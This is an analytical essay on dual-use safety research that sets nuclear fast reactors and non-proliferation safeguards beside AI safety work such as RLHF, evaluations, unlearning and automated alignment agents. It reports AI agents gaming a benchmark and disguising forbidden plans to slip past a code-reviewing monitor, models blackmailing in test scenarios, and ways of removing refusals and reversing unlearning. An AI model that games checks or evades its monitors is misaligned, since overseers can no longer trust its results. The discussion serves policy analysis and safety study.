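# Restricting Dual-Use Safety Research That Is Safer in One Configuration and Riskier in Another

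## How can one safety project be safer in one configuration and riskier in another?

Dual-use research produces results that serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Nuclear physics, microbiology and artificial intelligence (AI) all produce such results, and governments have tried since the 1940s to keep the benefits while limiting the harm. Projects meant to improve safety are the awkward cases, because the same work that reduces the danger can also lead to a harmful use.

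Fast reactors, for example, can burn plutonium, a metal that can fuel both power stations and bombs, and so shrink the stock that a government could turn into weapons. But a reactor of very similar design makes more plutonium than it burns if the operator surrounds the core with uranium.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a parallel case in AI. People rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. This helps the model behave as its users want, but it also makes the model better at ordinary tasks, so even a company with no interest in safety has a reason to copy it.

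### Terms

"Dual-use" has no settled meaning. Export control officials usually apply it to goods and software with both civilian and military uses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* explains that American rules on pathogen research use it more widely, for work that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The wider meaning suits safety research better, since a method can do harm without being used by a military.

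A result's configuration consists of the design settings, materials, scale, access and operator involved in its use. A program that finds security flaws protects a company that runs it on its own software and fixes the flaws, but a thief who runs it against the company's servers learns how to break in. Engineers can build the safer configuration into a design, but the owner can often undo it. Acton (2009), in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology*, made this point about civilian reactors and reprocessing plants, whose designers hoped technology would solve a problem that depends heavily on the owner's intentions.

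A capability externality is a gain in what an AI system can do that comes as a side effect of work meant to make it safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave an early and fairly exact account of the idea in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, using a graph with one axis for a safety measure and one for general capability. Research can move a model up the safety axis alone or up both axes, and any movement up the capability axis is the externality. They argued that greater capability has mixed effects on safety, because a more intelligent model avoids some failures but can also do more harm. They therefore asked researchers to measure both axes and show that the balance between them had improved.

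Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who lacked it (horizontal) or its growth among those who already have it (vertical). Many nuclear specialists use the word only for the horizontal kind. Analysts and officials from the Global South often insist that it covers both, because they see the growth of existing arsenals as part of the same problem. Both kinds matter for AI because a single research result can strengthen the leading laboratories and also reach newcomers.

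Programme drift occurs when a project moves from its agreed safe variant towards a more capable or more dangerous one. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and the participants may approve every step.

### Nuclear materials and the inspectors' arithmetic

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split when struck by neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. The two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The number identifies the isotope, a version of an element with a particular mass. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile.

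Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on low enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235. Uranium at or above that level counts as highly enriched, and a practical warhead needs at least 80 per cent, according to Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. The process that makes reactor fuel can therefore make bomb material if the operator takes it further.

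Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps, and it remains in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and uranium from that fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing are the most sensitive nuclear technologies because only they can provide weapon-grade material in usable form.

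The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use through inspections and material accounting, known as safeguards. The accounting relies on the fact that the mass of each isotope stays the same outside a reactor. At an enrichment plant, the uranium-235 that enters must equal the uranium-235 in the product plus the uranium-235 in the waste. Inspectors take periodic inventories, verify transfers in and out, and look for discrepancies. Because every measurement carries some error and inspectors can check only a sample, they gain statistical confidence, not certainty. They also look for misuse of declared plants. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, irradiates it, and removes it once it contains plutonium.

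The agency uses the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material should cause alarm. This is the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, and for plutonium it is 8 kilograms. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal parts, assuming it has already built the necessary facilities and prepared the other components.

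| Material | Significant quantity | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as the oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Reprocessing thus cuts the time available for a response from months to weeks, even if every gram stays under inspection.

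Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explained that a bomb can use less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, though people often read that figure as the minimum. The US Department of Energy works with 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore called the agency chronically underfunded. The threshold is hard to revise because it also determines the size of the inspection budget.

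### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Safeguards rest on a political exchange, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China.

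Under Article I, these five states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make, acquire or seek help in making them. In return, Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. Article III obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, so that peaceful nuclear energy is not diverted to weapons. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

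The text never mentions enrichment or reprocessing. It distinguishes peaceful from military purposes and permits both technologies for peaceful use, provided the material stays under inspection. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) accordingly reads Article IV as a right to a complete national fuel cycle, and accuses a group of states of obstructing that right with conditions it calls irrelevant. The governments that want those conditions worry that a country with a fuel plant is close to being able to make a bomb.

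Nearly every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though India, Israel and Pakistan are among the exceptions. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but only to specified items in those three and to selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Political agreement has been harder to reach, and the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed text (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Goodman (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026) attributed the latest deadlock to Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (*The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

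### How developers build an AI model, and who can hold one

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. In post-training, the stage that follows and includes RLHF, developers adapt the model to particular tasks and teach it which requests to refuse. A growing share of the progress in what models can do also comes from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international expert assessment. Developers therefore do much of their safety work and much of their capability work at the same stage, often with related tools.

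Specialists measure computing effort, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Compute attracts regulators because it is physical: a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house the chips, whereas data and algorithms can be sent as files.

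A developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers and sells access. If a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or strip out its refusals, and nobody can recall the published copies. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Closed access offers only partial protection. In tests that the update cites, skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past a model's safeguards about half the time.

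### Three routes from safety work to added risk

Sometimes the risk comes from a project's product, which someone can reconfigure. A reactor that burns plutonium, for example, can be converted into one that breeds it. Someone could repurpose shared AI research infrastructure in a similar way. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, observed that general software for safety experiments could also speed up capabilities work, and that chips provided for large safety studies could train harmful systems. They thought such software might add very little, given how much already exists. Restrictions on design, location and access work best against this kind of risk because there is an object to restrict.

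Knowledge and trained people can also move to other work, and inspecting the product will not detect this. One example in Acton's nuclear chapter is computer codes that model a reactor core, a plasma or the passage of radiation, which scientists may be able to adapt for weapon studies. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all built centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from technology they acquired illicitly from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. By contrast, Urenco's legal sales to the United States and France use black-box transfer, in which the buyer runs the machines without learning the classified details of their design.

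That arrangement is much harder to copy in joint research, where the partners are there to learn. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, founded in 1998, shows how far AI skills can spread. Its first head later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced the whole field. The laboratory was a commercial venture with no safety mandate, but people trained on a safety project would take their skills with them in the same way.

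The third route requires no transfer. A respectable project can legitimise a riskier programme elsewhere by making it look normal, profitable or safe. When General Electric and its partner Hitachi sought a licence for an American plant that would enrich uranium with lasers, Acton asked whether commercial success would inspire other states to try laser enrichment. Much of US policy on reprocessing since 1976 has rested on the assumption that American example influences other states, so Washington mostly refrained from reprocessing at home and urged others to refrain too. For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety research creates a false impression of safety and so brings models to market earlier. They replied that many companies then had no credible safety effort that could create this impression, but accepted that researchers should watch for the problem in future.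 This route is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because a government that builds a plant usually has several reasons and seldom lists imitation among them.

### Danger to everyone and loss of a lead

Bucknall and colleagues separate two worries about joint research that critics often conflate. A project could advance the global frontier of dangerous capability, and it could help a rival catch up.

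Collaboration can advance dangerous capabilities without eroding a laboratory's lead, or the reverse. If two rival laboratories jointly discover a training method that makes models better at both following instructions and breaking into computers, neither gains on the other, but everyone else faces more dangerous models from both. If the leading laboratory instead teaches its rival a technique it has used for years, the frontier doesn't move, but the leader gives up an advantage.

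The remedies differ as well. If a result is dangerous in anyone's hands, that is a reason not to produce it even alone, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. Losing a lead is a reason only against sharing, and it weakens once the rival has the knowledge from another source. Secrecy protects a lead but does little about the harm the holder could do with the result. A government can reasonably care about both concerns, but a limit written for one may work badly for the other.

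The same authors also warn that cooperating partners may see sensitive information, such as the weak points of a power grid under study, or plant a hidden flaw in a jointly built system.

### What any limit has to settle

Anyone restricting such a project has to decide what is forbidden, how others would detect a breach, who rules on doubtful cases, and what happens after a violation.

A rule can prohibit a purpose, a product, a method or a scale of activity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bases its prohibition on purpose and product, so a state may lawfully come quite close to having a weapon. A limit on kilograms or floating-point operations is easier to apply, but it misses dangers that do not grow with quantity.

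Outsiders can detect a breach only if it changes something they can observe. Stealing plutonium reduces the stockpile, which inspectors can measure, but copying model weights leaves the original intact. Chips and electricity consumption are closer to what nuclear inspectors are used to counting.

In the laser-enrichment case, nobody had the job of deciding whether the proliferation risk was acceptable. General Electric and Hitachi applied for their licence in 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American licensing body, considered its role in non-proliferation limited to the company's handling of classified information and left the rest to the executive branch. The executive branch and Congress as a whole ignored the question, and the commission granted the licence in September 2012. Of those with detailed knowledge of the process, only the applicant studied the proliferation risk,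 in a paper that was reportedly seven pages long, including three of author biographies.

Safeguards cannot physically stop a state from diverting material. Inspectors aim to deter diversion by the threat of early exposure. If they expose it, other governments must choose a response, and the treaty's text sets no penalty. A party may also withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The text does not require it to return the equipment it bought as a member, and it keeps its trained staff.

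## Which AI safety projects also raise capability or proliferation risks?

AI safety research ranges from agreeing on a definition of an AI accident to training models to obey instructions, and the risks of sharing it vary as widely. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas where states already cooperate or experts have urged them to. Verification covers technical ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers for safety research, and evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

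They rated joint work in each area on four risks:

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
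| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification carries relatively little risk because it mostly confirms what a developer already knows about its own system, and the partners can agree beforehand which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, using certified sensors whose agreed resolution limits the detail observers can see. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, is an exception because it could reveal properties that the developers had not known about.

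Protocols carry even less risk, because a group that writes down common practice invents no new technique and can leave out subjects that touch on national security. The danger is mostly political, since governments and companies have sometimes used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a partner can put a general tool to other uses, although partners who share a system can more easily see what the others are doing with it. Evaluations are riskier because good testers know how to get dangerous performance out of a model.

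These are expert judgements about whole areas, so a careless verification project could still do more damage than a careful evaluation. The four areas also leave out the training methods that change how a model behaves, which produce the best-known capability externality. Verification and protocols look safe partly because neither makes a model behave better, so governments that worked only on these would still need someone to do the riskier research.

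### Training on human preferences

The classic evidence that RLHF has the side effect of making models more capable dates from 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which simply continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, a method that OpenAI presented as alignment research (work to make models act as people intend) improved the product more than making the model over a hundred times larger did. RLHF probably added little knowledge, but it drew out abilities GPT-3 already had that users could not easily reach.

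The risk depends largely on what the raters reward. Rewarding a model for refusing to explain how to make a weapon adds little that customers would pay for, but the same software and the same kind of data yield a better product when raters reward working code and clear summaries. Developers want both, and raters can reward both in a single set of ratings, so the safer configuration is hard to separate from the riskier one.

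A model that reliably does what its operator wants is safer if the operator is careful, but it is also more useful to a malicious operator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) therefore argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and calls for safety methods that do not give anyone fine-grained control over a model. *Position* (2026) warns that a government could use the training that stops a model from describing a bomb to censor its descriptions of a massacre. It still opposes a halt to alignment research, because poorly aligned chatbots have already harmed users and mistakes will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision.

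Basic RLHF is no longer much of a secret. The *International AI Safety Report* describes it as well established, and open-source groups publish datasets, code and training recipes for improved versions. A joint RLHF project between rivals would give each of them little that it lacked, unless the partners brought unpublished ways of collecting and correcting human ratings. The partners could still advance frontier capabilities by finding a better method together.

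### Measuring the side effect

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* how often safety and capability rise together. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) and reduced them to one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability score agreed with their ranking on common safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. In every row below, a higher safety benchmark score means a safer model.

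| What the safety benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
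| Resisting prompts written by an attacking model | TAP | −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking weapons-related biological knowledge | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track general capability. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so several of the safety tests are hard to tell apart from capability tests. They called the resulting abuse "safetywashing", in which a company trains a larger model, the model's safety scores rise as a result, and the company reports progress on safety.

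The negative figures are more useful for finding safety work with few side effects. More capable models were more likely to agree with users too readily and knew more about dangerous biology, so those problems will not disappear as models improve. Work on them is less likely to be capability research labelled as safety research.

A correlation across finished models still does not show how one project changes one model, which anyone limiting a project needs to know. The direct check is to measure the same model before and after the work, on both of the axes that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to such a rule. Early work on making models robust to corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for capability. In a small case of programme drift, later researchers broke no agreement but moved towards measures that improve automatically as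 models get stronger.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same safety label often ranked the models differently. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour matched capability rankings more closely than they matched one another. The accuracy score from BBQ, a popular bias test, resembled a reasoning score, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Refusal was an exception, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which made them less useful.

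*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores on two knowledge tests tended to succeed at more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). The correlation with behavior shrank to −0.16 in a panel of 40 models, though the change may be due to chance. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, vanished when the sample grew to 18. A funder who used such correlations to set a limit would get a different answer depending on which models were in the sample.

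Papers also differ on whether a given benchmark measures alignment or capability. Ren and colleagues counted Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, as an alignment benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses the same leaderboard, by then renamed LMArena, to measure general capability, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between scores on it and its own measure of safety. People's preferences can reasonably be used to measure either alignment or capability, and RLHF poses much the same difficulty.

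### Testing for dangerous abilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Testers need to know the most the model can do, so they try different ways of getting its best performance, a process called elicitation. The techniques they discover can also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their reasoning models. A precise score for a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to develop that ability, because they can use it to measure their progress.

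Cooperation on evaluations is safer when partners share finished benchmarks or the software that runs them, choose subjects such as biased or false content, and leave each model with its owner. It becomes riskier when they pool elicitation techniques and expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, or let each other probe unreleased models. Technical measures can reduce some of this risk. Early prototypes of secure computing environments keep a tester's questions private during the evaluation, which would let a government laboratory test a foreign model without revealing the sensitive topics it is asking about.

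Most elicitation techniques add little to frontier capabilities compared with the work companies already do to improve their models, but they could do a good deal to help a rival that is behind catch up.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

A developer can filter hazardous material out of the pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. Unlearning has a poor record on open models. The *International AI Safety Report* cites studies that reversed it by fine-tuning, which is brief further training, on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering holds up better, especially for complex tasks such as developing a weapon, but a developer can't be certain that a filter caught everything in such large datasets.

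This work does little to advance AI capabilities because its purpose is to remove them. Companies hesitate to do it for the same reason. Knowledge of how software fails helps a model write code, so a developer who removed it to hinder hackers would also make its product worse.

Unlearning can create risk if a company believes it has deleted the dangerous knowledge and publishes a model's weights, because anyone with modest skill can then put the knowledge back. In that case, safety work would have led to a release that might otherwise not have happened. A filter that reliably recognises documents useful for making a pathogen could also compile a reading list for someone trying to make one. The safer configuration is therefore to filter data before training, keep the rejected documents private, and not treat unlearning as sufficient grounds for releasing weights.

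### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn why it gives the answers it does. A laboratory can use their methods to monitor its own model for signs of deception or other problems while keeping the weights on its servers. This is the safer configuration because the researchers only read the model's internal state.

The risk rises when researchers publish ways to edit a model's internal state and other people have the model's weights. In 2024 researchers showed that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. A developer can use that finding to make refusals more robust, but someone who has downloaded an open model can use it to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes similar methods for suppressing concepts such as violence inside a model, and notes that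 people who can fine-tune a model can often reverse them.

Interpretability might also help engineers design more capable models, but there is little evidence either way. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their comparison because it had no well-established benchmarks. A funder would have to judge how much such work would advance capabilities from its likely uses, and specialists can reasonably disagree about those.

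### Automated alignment researchers

Several research teams have built AI agents that do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the task of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the project, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the strong model does as well as one trained on correct answers. Because the scale measures how well the model performs its task, the best-scoring method would interest any developer short of good training data, even one who didn't care about supervision.

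In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, surveyed earlier work and proposed training methods. They trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, their top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

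For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the people 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour against $150.

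In a further trial, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

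The same agents could probably do capability research, because little in the set-up besides the benchmarks is specific to alignment. If someone replaced the deception tests with tests of mathematics or programming, the agents would search for methods that raised those scores instead. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but they warned that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. That is a reason to expect the agents to do at least as well at capability research. However, the agents' results are most relevant to post-training. They come from half-hour training runs, so they are weak evidence about gains that require thousands of chips.

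The study's evaluators rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A method that made the model much more capable would have passed this check. This was sensible for a team that wanted to make a product safer without making it worse, but a project meant to avoid capability gains would also need to limit increases in scores.

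The experiment also tested whether researchers can keep agents from using forbidden methods. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, use a larger model to generate data or train on the benchmarks, and a monitoring program read their code before each run. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the disguised plans reached the top three. The rate is only partly reassuring, because Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

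In the safer configuration, agents work on measurable failures in small models, with a fixed budget and a review of their code. The risk grows if their operators give them a frontier model, more chips and a capability score to raise. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other people can choose the configuration.

Harder alignment problems bring a danger unrelated to capability. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. AI agents doing this work could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors noticed, and a developer might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

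### Hardware that verifies how chips are used

An agreement to limit large training runs would need a way to check compliance. Engineers have proposed mechanisms in or around AI chips that would confirm how much computing a developer had done. Knowing how much compute a company used doesn't help anyone train a better model, so these mechanisms would add almost nothing to AI capabilities, though they raise problems of secrecy and sabotage.

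In the safer configuration, the device works without detailed knowledge of the chip it monitors and reports only the facts that the parties agreed to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the device in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, because a rival that helped build it might insert a backdoor and use it to fake compliance. They also expect the device to need protection against physical tampering and a fallback such as spot checks on chip shipments.

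A joint verification project becomes riskier if the partners must show one another their chip designs, or if inspectors walk through data centres and learn about the installed hardware and its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues note that a shared research cluster could be used to test verification methods, but the project, which falls in one of the lowest-risk rows of their table, would then take on the risks of shared infrastructure.

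### Does safety work give anyone an edge?

One reply is that much safety research gives nobody an advantage, so rivals lose nothing by sharing it. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, argues that "certain safety advances offer minimal competitive edge while serving a common interest". It compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. No company or country gains from AI accidents or successful malicious use, since the damage would hurt them all. When the conference reconvened in May 2026, participants repeated the argument, saying they thought each party would lose little or nothing by sharing much of the research, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property.

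The claim covers only certain advances, and the 2025 examples are some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The drafters cite Bucknall and colleagues for these examples, so the consensus adds many experts' support but no separate evidence. Protocols fit the claim well. So does chip verification, provided the parties can protect their hardware secrets. Evaluations fit it as long as the partners share tests and results but not their elicitation techniques.

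AI safety research can also improve capability, whereas an aircraft maker that learns why a rival's door failed does not end up with a faster aircraft. RLHF, OpenAI's alignment method, produced a model that people preferred to one over a hundred times its size. Automated researchers raise a similar concern, because a company that can use them to search for post-training methods at $4 an hour has an advantage in any kind of research that it can score automatically.

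Filtering and refusal training raise the opposite problem, because they can make the developer's product less useful. Rivals can share these methods without fear of helping one another, but each has a reason to let the others adopt them first, so a joint commitment to use them would be more valuable than joint research.

The argument may also weaken as safety methods improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, points out that alignment problems may hold back capability, because developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control. A company that solved those problems could use its agents for research or sell them for tasks its competitors would not risk automating. It would have a strong commercial reason to keep the solution to itself, and its government might have a strategic one.

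## Why is the safe variant of a reactor hard to lock in?

Nuclear policy specialists have argued for decades about safety projects that also advance a more dangerous technology, and their standard example is the fast reactor.

### Burner and breeder

Most power reactors use water to slow neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. A fast reactor uses a coolant that barely slows them, usually liquid sodium. Fast neutrons are less likely to split the atoms they meet, so the core needs richer fuel, often plutonium mixed with uranium. But plutonium releases more new neutrons for each fast neutron it absorbs than for each slow one. One of these new neutrons must keep the chain reaction going, and the designer can choose what happens to the rest.

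Breeder designers surround the core with a blanket of uranium-238, which absorbs escaping neutrons and turns into plutonium. The operator later removes the blanket and reprocesses it to recover the plutonium. Burner designers leave the blanket out, replace it with steel, or flatten the core so that more neutrons escape without making new fuel. They want to split plutonium and the other transuranics (elements heavier than uranium, such as americium and curium), which cause much of the long-lived hazard in spent fuel. One pass through the core destroys only some of this material, so a burner also needs a reprocessing plant to recycle the fuel many times.

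The conversion ratio is the fissile material a reactor makes divided by the fissile material it destroys. The reactor is a burner if the ratio is below 1 and a breeder if it is above 1. An illustrative reactor that destroys 300 kg of fissile material a year would make 180 kg at a ratio of 0.6, a net loss of 120 kg. At a ratio of 1.1 it would make 330 kg, a net gain of 30 kg, or nearly four of the IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantities.

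The ratio does not show where the plutonium forms. Suppose the breeder makes 240 kg of its 330 kg in the core and 90 kg in the blanket. Blanket plutonium is better for weapons because it contains little plutonium-240, an isotope that can set off a bomb too early. An owner who diverted the whole blanket would have eleven significant quantities, not four, and could keep the reactor running by adding 60 kg of plutonium from ordinary spent fuel. A reactor with a ratio below 1 can also have a small blanket, so limiting the ratio alone would not stop its owner from making weapon-quality plutonium.

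Burning plutonium is also slow. Lyman (2006), in *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership*, put the amount in American spent fuel at about 500 tonnes. Forty reactors each burning 120 kg a year would need about a century to destroy it, and any agreement to keep them in the safer configuration would have to last as long.

### How burner research helps the breeder

Burners and breeders share most of their difficult engineering, including the sodium systems and the materials that must survive years of fast neutrons. Acton concluded in 2009 that American support for the burner would inevitably help to develop the breeder. The Generation IV International Forum, a US-led group of governments that coordinates research on new reactors, had already acknowledged in its 2002 road map that all the fast reactor designs under consideration could contribute equally to burning or breeding. According to Acton,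 this wording was a concession to members with different priorities. The cooperation thus depended partly on leaving the configuration open, and a government that wanted breeders could benefit from work that another government funded for burners.

Designers have proposed ways to lock in the safer configuration. One is to reprocess the blanket together with the driver, which dilutes the high-quality blanket plutonium with poorer material. Acton objected that a state could reprocess them separately, and that no technical, legal or political barrier would prevent it. Another proposal is to add americium-241 to fresh fuel so that the spent fuel contains more plutonium-240. This would work only if every foreign supplier sold nothing but the altered fuel and buyers able to make their own fuel did not make the ordinary kind. Americium also emits gamma radiation, which makes the fuel harder to handle,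 so Acton expected the industry to resist. He added that most experts thought the extra plutonium-240 would make little difference.

His most telling example is DUPIC, a scheme South Korea and Canada were studying to reuse spent fuel from ordinary pressurised-water reactors in CANDUs, the heavy-water reactors that Canada sells. Considered alone, this is an improvement. Heavy-water reactors worry inspectors because their spent fuel usually contains plutonium that is easier to extract and use in weapons, and the recycled fuel makes that plutonium less attractive. Workers would also grind the fuel instead of dissolving it, so the plant would be considerably harder to convert to military use than a conventional reprocessing plant.

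But Canada hoped that DUPIC would revive demand for its reactors, and a customer who bought one could run it on natural uranium instead. That would be legal, and the customer could blame costs or claim that the DUPIC plant needed repairs. The scheme could leave more countries owning the type of reactor that inspectors worry about. Acton concluded more broadly that designs that resist proliferation only if states use them in the "right" way could increase the opportunities for proliferation, unless governments also found political means of deterring misuse.

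His argument is about what owners could do, and there is no record of how often they would convert burners because no country has run a fleet of them. A government that already has a quicker route to a bomb would have little reason to buy a burner and convert it. The argument is stronger against spreading the technology to new owners than against research by states that already have breeders or weapons.

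### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

The US Department of Energy made the burner a central part of the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP), which it announced in February 2006. Supplier countries would lease reactor fuel to other countries and take back the spent fuel, and the customers would promise not to build their own fuel plants. The suppliers would reprocess the spent fuel without ever isolating pure plutonium, then burn the resulting mixture in fast reactors. A few months earlier, Samuel Bodman, the energy secretary, had said he wanted "a global norm of no separated plutonium".

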